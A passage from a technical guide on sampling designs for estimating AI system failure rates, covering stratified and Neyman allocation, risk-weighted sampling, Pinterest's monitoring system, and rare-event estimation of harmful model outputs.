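The developer must be able to assign every unit in the frame to a stratum before anyone grades it. The log usually records the product, the tools the model could use, the language and the type of customer, so strata based on these take almost no work to create. Strata can also be ranges of an automatic score, such as a classifier's estimate of the chance that a reply is wrong, but then the developer has to compute the score for every unit in the frame. A division is useful if failure rates differ between the strata, or if somebody wants to know the rate in each one.

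The developer next counts the units in each stratum, sets a quota for each (the number to grade), draws that many units at random within the stratum and grades them. Finally, it recombines the results according to each stratum's share of the traffic. If stratum h has a share W_h of the traffic and an observed failure rate p̂_h, the overall estimate is

p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h

Suppose the developer grades 3,333 requests from each stream and finds 7 failures in chat, 67 among the coding agents and 333 among the API jobs. Pooling the three samples gives 407 failures in 9,999 requests, or 4.1%, which is far too high because API jobs make up a third of the sample but only a twentieth of the traffic. The stratified estimate is 0.80 × 0.21% + 0.15 × 2.01% + 0.05 × 9.99% = 0.97%.

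This estimate is unbiased whatever the quotas, as long as the developer fixes them in advance and every stratum gets at least one unit. The quotas do affect the variance. If n_h is the quota and S_h² is the variance of the scores within the stratum, which is p_h(1 − p_h) when each unit either fails or doesn't, then

variance = Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h

(This leaves out the small correction for sampling without replacement.)

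### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

An allocation rule divides the grading budget among the strata. Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the budget as it has of the traffic. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same quota. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, sets each quota in proportion to W_h × S_h, where W_h is the stratum's share of traffic and S_h is the standard deviation of its outcomes. A stratum therefore gets more gradings if it is large or if its outcomes vary a lot.

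The table shows the results of each rule with 10,000 gradings. Multiplying the variance by the sample size makes the designs comparable at any budget. The margins are for 95% intervals, in percentage points.

| Allocation | Chat | Coding agents | API jobs | Variance × sample size | Margin, all traffic | Margin, API jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random (average draw) | 8,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 0.00951 | 0.19 | 2.6 |
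| Proportional | 8,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 0.00904 | 0.19 | 2.6 |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.00583 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Neyman | 4,980 | 2,930 | 2,090 | 0.00515 | 0.14 | 1.3 |

Neyman allocation gives chat 50% of the budget, coding agents 29% and API jobs 21%. Grading about 5,400 outputs divided this way gives an estimate as precise as one from a simple random sample of 10,000.

Neyman allocation works because it puts gradings where they reduce the variance most. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that adding a unit to a stratum that already has n_h reduces the variance by W_h²S_h² / (n_h(n_h + 1)), and that always adding the next unit where this reduction is largest gives the best possible allocation. Under proportional quotas, one more API job reduces the variance about 45 times as much as one more chat. Under equal quotas, one more chat reduces it nearly six times as much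 as one more API job. Under Neyman quotas, the next grading reduces it by about the same amount wherever it goes.

For rare failures, S_h is roughly the square root of the failure rate. API jobs fail 50 times as often as chats, so their sampling rate should be about seven times as high.

Proportional allocation gains only 5% over simple random sampling here. The variance of a simple random sample has two parts:

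p(1 − p) = Σ W_h S_h² + Σ W_h (p_h − p)²

The first part, 0.00904, comes from variation within streams, and the second, 0.00047, comes from differences between their failure rates. Proportional allocation removes only the second part. That part is small because 90% of requests succeed even in the worst stream, so knowing which stream a request came from does little to help predict whether it failed.

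Strata help much more when they account for a large part of the variation. Pinterest measures search quality by rating the top 25 results for a query on a five-point relevance scale and combining the ratings into one score. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*, Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025) divided queries into strata by subject and popularity and used Neyman allocation. With 2,000 queries, the reported standard deviation was 0.096, compared with 0.184 under simple random sampling. That is about 48% lower (the paper gives 52%), which reduces the variance by nearly three-quarters.

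At the same time, Pinterest replaced human raters with a fine-tuned language model, which made larger samples affordable. Together, these changes reduced the minimum detectable change in an experiment from 1.3–1.5% to 0.25% or less. Wang and colleagues credit most of this reduction to stratification. But they also report a further fall in the standard deviation, to 0.061 with 5,000 queries, which is almost exactly what the larger sample alone would produce. The improvement also applies only to random error. The model's labels exactly matched human labels 73.7% of the time, and to avoid bias, Pinterest still uses human labels for experiments that change its relevance ranking model.

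Equal allocation works well in the three-stream example because the smallest stream has the highest failure rate. If all three streams failed equally often, equal quotas would give twice the variance of a simple random sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns of the same problem with strata based on a model's confidence. When most outputs fall into one or two strata, equal quotas oversample the small strata and undersample the large ones.

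Grading costs can also differ between strata. According to Morikawa and colleagues, the best quotas are then proportional to W_h S_h / √c_h, where c_h is the cost of grading one unit. If a coding task takes nine times as long to grade as a chat or an API job, the coding agents' share of the sample falls from 29% to 12%, although coding tasks still take over half of the graders' time.

### Minimum quotas for groups that matter

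Neyman allocation minimises the variance of the overall rate, but the developer may also need a good estimate for each group. Suppose the customers who run API jobs want to know their failure rate to within 1 percentage point. The formula for a single rate gives a sample of 1.96² × 0.09 / 0.01², or about 3,460 jobs, but Neyman allocation assigns this group only 2,090.

The developer can set the quota for API jobs at its minimum of 3,460 gradings and divide the remaining 6,540 between the other two groups by Neyman's rule, which gives chat about 4,120 and coding agents about 2,420. If this left another group below its own minimum, the developer would set that group's quota at its minimum too and divide the rest again. The margin for all traffic rises only from 0.141 to 0.146 points. Moderate departures from the optimum widen the margin only slightly, so the developer has no reason to give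 an important group too few gradings.

Minimums are harder to meet when there are many groups. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes at least 300 gradings without a failure. For 40 languages that is 12,000 gradings, more than the whole budget. The developer would have to report some languages together or add up each language's samples over several months.

### Pilot samples

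To use Neyman allocation, the developer needs to know how variable each stratum is, which depends on the failure rates it is trying to estimate. Last month's rates are usually good enough. For a new product, the developer could first grade a small pilot sample and use the results to set each stratum's quota for the rest of the sample.

When failures are rare, a pilot can lead to a very poor division of the gradings. If the pilot contains 100 requests from each stream, there is an 82% chance that it contains no chat failures. The estimate of S_h for chat is then zero, and the formula allocates no further gradings to a stream with 80% of the traffic. Even if the pilot estimates of S_h for the other two streams are exactly right, the overall estimate from 10,000 gradings will have nearly 14 times the variance it would have with a simple random sample. The developer's confidence interval won't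 reflect this, because the 100 chats without a failure contribute nothing to the estimated variance.

Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, found that in experiments with two groups, Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can give a higher variance than an even split, especially when the groups are about equally variable or the outcome has heavy tails (occasional extreme values). Rare failures are an extreme case of heavy tails, since nearly every score is 0 and a few are 1. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, traces this problem to trusting a small estimate of the variance and considers trimming the allocation to fix it.

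There are several ways to prevent a quota from collapsing:

- The allocation algorithm in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets a minimum number of units per stratum and a floor under each estimated variance.
- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, do without a pilot. They estimate each stratum's standard deviation from how consistently a smaller model answers the same questions, then add 0.75 to every estimate. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.5, so the formula never samples one stratum more than 1.67 times as densely as another. On four benchmarks, with 70 labels, this reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with simple random sampling.
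- The developer can add one failure and one success to each pilot count. If the pilot finds 0, 2 and 10 failures in the three streams, the quotas become 66%, 21% and 13% of the budget, and the variance is only 12% above the optimum.

Morikawa and colleagues choose the stratum for each new unit after seeing the grades so far, rather than fixing the allocation once. Their method keeps a range of plausible variances for each stratum, draws one value at random from each range, and samples the next unit from the stratum where those values imply the largest reduction in error. A stratum with few grades has a wide range, so its drawn value is sometimes high enough that the method samples it again. In a test on online comments with known labels, the squared error stayed within about 8% of the error achievable if the variances were known exactly, and was 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation.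 When the pilot was sparse, methods that treated the early variance estimates as exact could have more than ten times the error.

### Strata based on automatic scores

If a language model has scored every output, evaluators can average its scores and correct that average using the differences between human and model grades in a sample. The estimate's random error then depends on how much those differences vary. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) therefore sets each stratum's quota in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the differences within it. If a quota exceeds the number of outputs in its stratum, evaluators grade all of them and divide the rest of the budget among the other strata.

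Mozer and colleagues tested this on 5,294 pupils' essays from an education trial and 25,996 from a public collection. Human graders and ChatGPT had both scored every essay, so the researchers could check what a 30% sample would have shown. With proportional quotas, stratifying by ChatGPT's score, combined with essay length in the larger collection, reduced the variance by about 20%. This worked because ChatGPT's errors differed between strata. It scored essays too high throughout, but by much more when it rated them highly. In the trial's control group, its average error was 0.46 points in the lowest-scored stratum and 1.75 in the highest.

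Their own allocation rule added only another 3% or 4% in the samples they report, even though they gave it the true standard deviations, which no evaluator would have. They recommend proportional allocation by default. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports a larger saving from unequal review rates, up to 12.9% of the human budget, but in a case where the model's scores explained 80% of the variance in human ratings in one stratum and only 10% in the other.

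### A comparison on 27 evaluation tasks

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, October 2026) separates the benefit of stratifying from the benefits of correcting the estimate, changing the quotas and running a pilot. The researchers used four datasets in which every item already had a human label. They hid the labels and revealed only those for the items each method selected, so they could compare every estimate with the true answer.

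| Dataset | Items | Human label | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 pairs of answers | Which answer is better | Mistral and Qwen, two language models |
| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 pairs | Which answer is better | Mistral and Qwen |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 pairs | Which answer is better | Mistral and Qwen |
| AttributedQA | 1,000 answers from each of 19 systems | Whether the cited evidence supports the answer | AutoAIS, an automatic check of the evidence |

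The three preference datasets gave eight tasks, because each had two graders and Chatbot Arena had a second quantity to estimate. The AttributedQA systems gave 19 more. In the main comparisons, a quarter of the items received human labels. The reference method divided each existing group of items (such as each of HelpSteer3's four task types) into ten strata by automatic score. It then sampled from each stratum in proportion to its size and took the weighted average of the human labels. "Error" below means expected squared error.

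Stratifying by score reduced the error by 7% to 38% on the preference tasks, and by about two-thirds for one of the AttributedQA systems. The benefit disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores at random, so it came from the information in the scores.

They next kept the samples the same and changed only the estimate, adjusting it when the sampled items had unusually high or low scores for their stratum. This added little when the scores had already been used to stratify the sample. With ten bins, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by another 1.00% to 5.27%. That is an upper limit, because they calculated the correction from the full set of human labels. The regularised version that an evaluator could fit to the sample ranged from a 2.5% reduction to a 0.5% increase. Without score strata, a fitted correction reduced the error by 5% to 38% on the preference tasks,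 almost the same range as stratification alone.

The allocation test changed only the quotas and kept the estimation method the same. It approximated Neyman allocation by using the automatic scores to predict how much the human labels would vary. For example, if AutoAIS puts the chance that the evidence supports an answer at 98%, the predicted variance is 0.98 × 0.02. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but the change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. On the preference tasks, it ranged from a 7.1% reduction to a 3.9% increase.

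The best result came from a system whose five lowest-scoring strata had no variation in their human labels. Extra labels there were useless, and the formula moved them to strata where they helped. In the worst case, the answers in the top stratum had scores close to 1, so the formula predicted almost no variation and reduced that stratum's quota from 25 labels to five. But human raters had accepted only 77% of those answers. With five labels instead of 25, the stratum contributed over six times as much variance to the estimate.

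Automatic scores that are accurate on average can still be a poor guide to allocation if they are most confident on outputs that people grade differently. A partial remedy is to make the scores less confident by moving the predicted probabilities closer together before setting the quotas. This lowered the error in 20 of the 27 tasks, while moving the probabilities further apart raised it in 26.

### Pilots, intervals and rankings in the same study

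Liu and colleagues also tried spending a fifth of the labels on a pilot and using the results to set the remaining quotas. When they pooled all the labels at the end, this had a lower error than the reference method for 14 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but quotas based on the scores alone had a lower error than the pilot-based quotas for all 19. On the preference tasks, the pilot-based quotas never had a lower error than the reference method.

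Pooling the pilot labels with later ones also introduces bias. If a stratum's pilot labels happen to agree closely with the scores, the rule assigns the stratum few further labels, so the pilot labels keep a large weight in its average, whereas if they disagree, the rule assigns many more labels and the pilot labels count for less. The resulting bias was as large as 1.83 percentage points. Two alternative formulas avoid the bias, but their variance was so high that one never beat the reference and the other beat it for only one of the 19 systems.

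Averaging the pilot-based and score-based quotas worked better. It had a lower error than score-based quotas for 17 of the 19 systems, with a median reduction of 7.4%, but for only one of the eight preference tasks. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, compared with 75% to 91% for purely pilot-based quotas.

Removing the bias did not fix the intervals. With one of the unbiased formulas, coverage was still only 85% to 93%, because the estimated variance was right on average but usually too low. A few very high estimates made up for many low ones, and in 27% to 46% of runs the estimate was less than half the true variance. An evaluator runs the procedure only once, so their estimate will probably be too low.

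Score-based quotas gave better estimates for most of the 19 systems, but they were worse at identifying the best one. With 250 labels per system, they identified it 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for proportional quotas. With 100 labels, the rates were 85.8% and 89.9%. The best system was one of the six for which score-based quotas raised the error, in its case by 51%, and a noisier estimate for the best system makes it more likely that another will score higher by chance. A developer choosing between models should therefore use old data with known labels to test how often its sampling plan identifies the best one.

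Liu and colleagues recommend proportional sampling from five to ten score strata, or fewer if the budget is small, for teams that have automatic scores but no relevant past human labels. Neyman allocation nearly halved the variance in the three-stream example, but the standard deviations there differ by a factor of almost seven, and the developer knows the failure rates from earlier months. In the essays that Mozer and colleagues studied, the standard deviations differed by a factor of 1.6 at most. A developer can combine the two approaches by using past failure rates to divide the budget between streams, then sampling proportionally from the score strata within each stream.

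### Weighting after the draw

A developer that has already drawn a simple random sample can still use the strata through post-stratification, which means sorting the graded units into strata afterwards and applying the same formula, Σ W_h p̂_h, with the known traffic shares. Suppose a random draw of 10,000 contains 545 API jobs instead of the expected 500. If every stream fails at its usual rate, the raw failure rate will be about 1.00%, but weighting each stream by its true share gives 0.96%.

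Post-stratification has nearly the same variance as proportional allocation when the sample is large. The extra variance comes from not controlling how many units fall in each stratum, and is approximately

Σ (1 − W_h) S_h² / n²

With 10,000 requests this is negligible. With 200, it cancels the 5% gain from proportional allocation, because the API estimate is based on about ten jobs. Post-stratification can't choose the number of API jobs in the sample, as Neyman allocation does, because chance has already determined it.

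Weighting by stream also helps when some sampled units remain ungraded. Suppose API jobs fail more often than chats, and graders skip a third of the API jobs but few chats. The raw failure rate will then be too low, and weighting corrects it by restoring each stream's share. This removes the bias only if the skipped jobs fail as often as the graded ones in the same stream. The developer should choose the strata before looking at the grades. Otherwise it could try several weightings and publish the most flattering result.

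### Strata that are too small

It is easy to create too many strata. Three streams, ten languages, four customer types and two tool settings make 240 combinations. A stratum with one graded unit gives no estimate of its variance, and one with two gives a very poor estimate. When Liu and colleagues used only 100 labels on HelpSteer3, dividing each of its four groups into ten score bins made 40 strata, 30 of which received only two labels each. Five bins per group gave a lower error.

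For rare failures, even hundreds of units may be too few. If the developer grades 500 chats and finds no failures, chat's estimated contribution to the variance is zero. Yet by the rule of three, the chat failure rate could be as high as 0.6%, which would add 0.48 percentage points to the overall rate. A simple safeguard is to add one failure and one success to the count when calculating the variance, but not when calculating the rate. For 500 chats without a failure, the variance is then calculated as if the failure rate were about 0.2%.

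Before drawing the sample, the developer can also merge small strata that it expects to have similar failure rates. This usually has little effect on the estimate of the overall rate. A new product with 0.05% of the traffic can't add more than 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate, even if all its outputs fail. If the developer needs to know how well that product works, it should give the product its own quota.

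## Finding rare failures without distorting the rate

When failures are rare, a simple random sample consists almost entirely of outputs with nothing wrong. A developer can find more failures by grading a larger share of suspicious outputs than of ordinary ones. Failures are then heavily overrepresented in the sample, but if the developer knows each output's chance of selection, it can weight the results to estimate the true rate.

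### Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs

Suppose an invented chat service runs a cheap classifier over all its outputs. The classifier flags 2% of them, and 20% of the flagged outputs are bad. Of the other 98%, only 0.05% are bad. The true rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.05% = 0.449%. The service can afford 5,000 gradings, which it could divide in several ways:

| Design | Flagged outputs graded | Unflagged outputs graded | Bad outputs found, on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
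|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 100 | 4,900 | 22 | 0.095 |
| Even split | 2,500 | 2,500 | 501 | 0.047 |
| Neyman allocation | 1,340 | 3,660 | 269 | 0.042 |
| Flagged only | 5,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.011, plus a bias of −0.049 |

The even split halves the standard error. A simple random sample would need about 20,500 gradings to match that. Neyman allocation reduces the error slightly more but finds only about half as many bad outputs.

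Grading only flagged outputs misses 11% of all failures. The total error is about 0.05 points, hardly worse than with the even split, but grading more flagged outputs would not reduce it. The service also can't know how many failures it is missing unless it grades some unflagged outputs, and the missing share can grow. If users find a new way to get bad replies that the classifier doesn't recognise, the true rate will rise but the estimate from flagged outputs will stay the same.

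The even split has a weakness too, because its 2,500 unflagged outputs will contain only 1.25 bad ones on average, and none 29% of the time (0.9995²⁵⁰⁰ = 0.29). When they contain none, the estimate is about 0.40%, and the usual variance formula treats 98% of the traffic as adding no uncertainty. It gives a standard error of 0.016 points, a third of the true value, and a 95% interval of 0.37% to 0.43%, which doesn't contain the true rate. Adding one failure and one success to the unflagged count when calculating the variance widens the interval to between 0.32% and 0.48%. Grading more unflagged outputs also helps, but cutting the chance of finding no failures to 5% would take about 6,000 of them.

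### Weighting each output by its chance of selection

Many classifiers produce a risk score instead of a yes-or-no flag, so a developer can give every output its own chance of selection. Let πᵢ be the chance that output i ends up in the sample, N the number of outputs in the sampling frame, and yᵢ 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

Suppose the chat service's log holds a million outputs, of which 20,000 are flagged. Grading 2,500 of the flagged outputs gives each a 1 in 8 chance of being selected, and grading 2,500 of the 980,000 unflagged outputs gives each a 1 in 392 chance. If the sample contains 500 bad flagged outputs and one bad unflagged output, weighting them by 8 and 392 gives an estimated failure rate of (500 × 8 + 1 × 392) / 1,000,000 = 0.439%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 501 / 5,000, or about 10%.

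The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator applies when the developer samples with replacement, so that the same output can come up twice and count twice. If qᵢ is the chance of picking output i on any single draw, and there are n draws, then

p̂ = (1/(nN)) × Σ yᵢ/qᵢ

Both estimators are unbiased if every output in the frame has a nonzero chance of being sampled. The Hájek estimator is the weighted average Σwy / Σw, with w = 1/π. It has a small bias, but often much less variance than the Horvitz-Thompson estimator when the weights differ a lot. With fixed quotas for flagged and unflagged outputs, the weights add up to N, so the Hájek and Horvitz-Thompson estimates are equal.

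The square-root rule for Neyman quotas also applies to single outputs. When failures are rare, an output's best chance of selection is roughly proportional to the square root of its probability of being bad. In the example, flagged outputs are 400 times as likely to be bad as unflagged ones, so their sampling rate should be about 20 times as high. The even split makes it 49 times as high, which finds more failures but leaves too few gradings for the unflagged outputs.

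Very low chances of selection are dangerous because they create very large weights. A bad output with a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection counts as 100,000 failures if it is selected. A developer can limit the weights by setting a minimum chance of selection for every output, however safe it looks.

The even split is as precise as a simple random sample of 20,500 outputs. Kish's formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is the usual summary of how uneven weights affect precision, but here it gives only about 2,600, roughly half the number of outputs graded. The formula assumes that an output's weight is unrelated to whether it is bad, whereas the developer deliberately gave low weights to the outputs most likely to be bad. The estimated variance is a better measure of precision for this kind of sample.

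### Pinterest's daily system

Pinterest has used unequal sampling chances every day for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to content violating its policies. The content is whatever users see on the site, not just AI outputs, but the method would work for any large log with a risk score. Each item that received at least one view that day gets a sampling weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

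where C is its number of views and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. If an item is too new to have a score, the system can give it the day's median. With ν and γ both set to 1, an item with 10,000 views and a risk score of 0.01 has almost the same chance of selection as one with 100 views and a score of 0.9. Setting γ to zero ignores the risk score, and setting ν below 1 reduces the influence of views. If the score were the true probability of a violation, the square-root rule would make γ = 0.5 a good choice.

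The population can run to tens of millions of items a day, so Pinterest uses weighted reservoir sampling, which needs one pass through the data and little memory. For each item, the program draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates

key = −ln(U) / w

The program keeps the m items with the smallest keys, so it only has to store the m smallest seen so far. Items with larger weights tend to have smaller keys and are therefore more likely to be selected. The program also saves the largest key it kept, τ, to calculate each item's chance of selection, which is approximately 1 − exp(−wτ) for an item with weight w.

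A language model labels the sampled items, and the system estimates the share of views that went to violations by dividing the weighted views of violating items by the weighted views of all sampled items. If pᵢ is the chance of picking item i on one draw, this is

θ̂ = Σ(CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/pᵢ)

The risk score affects only which items the model labels, so a poor score widens the interval without biasing the estimate. When Pinterest updates the scoring model, it samples with both the old and the new scores and checks that the estimates agree within their margins of error. The system also stores each sampled item's views by country, part of the site and so on, so analysts can calculate a rate for any of these groups from the same sample.

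Dobi and colleagues compared this design with one that used views alone, over a year of production data. For the same number of labels, this design's sample had 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times the share of violations in three policy areas. The estimates did not necessarily become more precise by the same factors. In the chat service example, the even split raises the share of bad outputs in the sample 22-fold but cuts the variance only about fourfold. Dobi and colleagues compared interval widths directly in a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations. Its settings imply that adding the risk score should raise the share of violations in the sample about fourfold and make the interval about half as wide.

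Several limits remain:

- For very rare violations, the daily intervals are still wide. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in its typical configurations, and it may need more labels or a weekly estimate.
- A few items with large weights can move the whole estimate. With ν and γ at 1, a violation with a risk score of 0.01 counts 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9.
- In many policy areas, sampling error causes less of the day-to-day variation than inconsistent labels and changes in what people are viewing. Larger samples don't fix either of these.
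- Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't check the absolute precision.

Its weekly alerts and its optional correction for labelling errors require further calculations.

### Combining risk scores with strata

Sampling by risk score alone leaves the number of outputs from each part of the traffic to chance. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines risk-based sampling with stratification. The method gives each stratum a quota proportional to its size, samples riskier items more often within it, and then combines the strata's Hansen-Hurwitz estimates as in ordinary stratified sampling.

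The tests used six datasets, including medical records, credit data and images. Each method was scored by relative efficiency, which is the squared error of a simple random sample divided by the squared error of the method. A score of 2 means that random sampling would need about twice as many labels for the same accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong 0.99% of the time, the method combining strata and risk scores scored 8.97 with 100 labels. On breast cancer data with 50 labels, the combined method scored 1.65, while sampling by risk alone scored 0.92, slightly worse than random sampling. On credit data, where errors were common, the combined method scored 1.42, compared with 1.11 for strata alone and 1.02 for risk scores alone.

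The combined method did worse than risk scores alone on a smaller set of digits (2.20 against 3.44). Proportional quotas can cause this because they stop the sample from shifting towards the strata with most of the errors. In the chat service example, a proportional quota for flagged outputs would be just 100.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that their method beats ordinary stratified sampling if it lowers the average variance within strata, weighted by stratum size. But this condition is almost the same as the conclusion, and nobody can check it without labels. The experiments are better evidence, but they cover conventional classifiers, not chatbots or agents. A developer with old labelled traffic could run the same comparison on it before choosing a design.

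### Estimating accuracy for code models

A sample that finds many failures can still give a poor estimate of how often they occur. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on 17 fine-tuned models that classify computer code. The models identified duplicate functions, security vulnerabilities or technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain). Every item already had a correct label, so the researchers could compare each estimate with the model's true accuracy.

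They tried 13 sampling methods, 12 of which used a score for how likely the model was to be wrong. The table shows results with 200 labels when that score came from the model's confidence in its answer. The error is the typical distance, in percentage points, between the estimated and true accuracy. The number in brackets is how many failures were in the sample.

| Method | Duplicate code | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities |
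|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 2.5 (41) | 3.4 (80) | 3.4 (77) |
| KCenterHT: strata spread across the range of scores | 1.9 (42) | 2.8 (80) | 3.1 (76) |
| SUPS: risk-proportional, with replacement | 2.6 (44) | 3.2 (89) | 3.7 (83) |
| DeepEST: adaptive search for failures | 5.6 (76) | 8.2 (102) | 8.5 (95) |
| RHC-S: risk-proportional, without replacement | 9.1 (83) | 11.7 (102) | 12.5 (92) |

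In this table, DeepEST and RHC-S found the most failures, but their accuracy estimates had two to four times as much error as those from random sampling. KCenterHT found about as many failures as random sampling and gave the best estimates. A team looking for failures to debug should therefore use a different sample from a team reporting a success rate.

These models failed often, at rates of 25% to 58% on technical debt and 31% to 54% on vulnerabilities. A random sample therefore already contains many failures, which leaves less to gain from targeting.

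Some of the large errors may also come from how the researchers implemented the methods. Sampling without replacement should have slightly less variance than sampling with replacement, as Dobi and colleagues found at Pinterest, but here RHC-S had over three times the error of SUPS. Pivotal sampling found 60 failures on the vulnerability task, and systematic sampling found 89. As Asgari and colleagues describe them, both methods base each item's chance of selection on the same scores, so on average they should find about the same number.

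If the code miscalculates the chances of selection, the weights will be wrong and even an unbiased formula will give a biased estimate. A developer can check for this by drawing many samples from labelled data and comparing the average estimate with the known rate. The three tasks Asgari and colleagues studied all involve choosing a label. They left out code generation, where failures and confidence scores are harder to define.

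### Rare prompts and rare answers

A failure rate of one in 100,000 could mean that one prompt in 100,000 gets a bad answer every time, or that every prompt gets a bad answer once in 100,000 attempts. Ordinary traffic logs, with one answer per prompt, can't distinguish the two cases because the expected number of failures is the same. Rerunning each failed prompt many times can distinguish them. If Q(c) is the chance that prompt c gets a bad answer, the target rate is the average of Q(c) over all the prompts in the traffic.

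Risk-based sampling from a log works well for rare prompts that a classifier can recognise, such as questions about weapons, but it does not make a model repeat a rare answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied rare answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by asking five small open models 313 harmful questions up to 10,000 times each. They asked the questions directly, without trying to trick the models.

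| Model | Questions with a harmful answer on a single, most-likely reply | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling one answer per question is therefore a poor way to find out whether a harmful answer is possible. But another model graded these answers, and its mistakes strongly affect how many questions appear to have at least one harmful answer in 10,000. If the grader wrongly marked an average of one in every 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, about 63% of questions would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did.

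Brute force is also expensive. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes, an event with probability μ occurs about once in every 1/μ ordinary runs. Angell and colleagues reduce this cost with importance sampling. They modify a copy of the model so that harmful answers become more common, sample from the copy, and correct for the change. If p(x) is the original model's probability of producing answer x, q(x) is the copy's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

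Q̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

This applies the idea behind the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator to possible answers instead of logged outputs. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the modified copy gives it once in ten. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer appears about 50 times, and each appearance counts as 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The original model would need about 10,000 attempts to produce the answer once.

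The modified copy must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. If it mostly produces a different kind of harmful answer, nearly all the samples will have tiny weights, and the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally very high. Angell and colleagues keep the copy close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities or by switching back to the original partway through the answer.

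The method's estimates matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, with the largest gains where bad answers were rarest. These checks can't confirm the lowest estimates, such as the five-in-a-trillion chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question. The brute-force runs had 10,000 answers per question, so even a run without a single harmful answer only shows that the rate is below about 0.03%.

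An estimate for one prompt also can't be assumed to hold for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful answer. The chance of a harmful answer still often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. A developer that wants the rate of harmful answers across its traffic therefore has to estimate Q(c) for a random sample of real prompts and average the results.

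Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Their method needs access to the model's weights, which most outside evaluators don't have. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the unmodified model and, at intervals, shift sampling towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

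A related approach breaks a tiny probability into several larger ones. Suppose one run in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on for six levels. The final event then has a probability of one in a million, but each step is easy to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this to rare inputs, estimating how often a random input makes a particular token (a word or part of a word) the model's top choice. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole field as "still in its infancy".

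### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A deployed model receives far more prompts than any test includes, and some of them will be riskier than anything in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how much riskier in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure the chance of a bad answer for each test prompt, look at how the highest chances grow with the number of prompts, and extend that trend to the number expected in deployment.

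Jones and colleagues rely on a trend from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums. If Q(n) is the chance of a bad answer that only one prompt in n exceeds, then −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose Q is one in a million (10⁻⁶) for n = 100 and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for n = 1,000. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. At n = 10,000 it would be 2.67, so Q would be about 0.2%, and at n = 100,000 it would be 1.78, so Q would be about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

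Researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using between 100 and 1,000 test prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. Forecasts that are too low matter more than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

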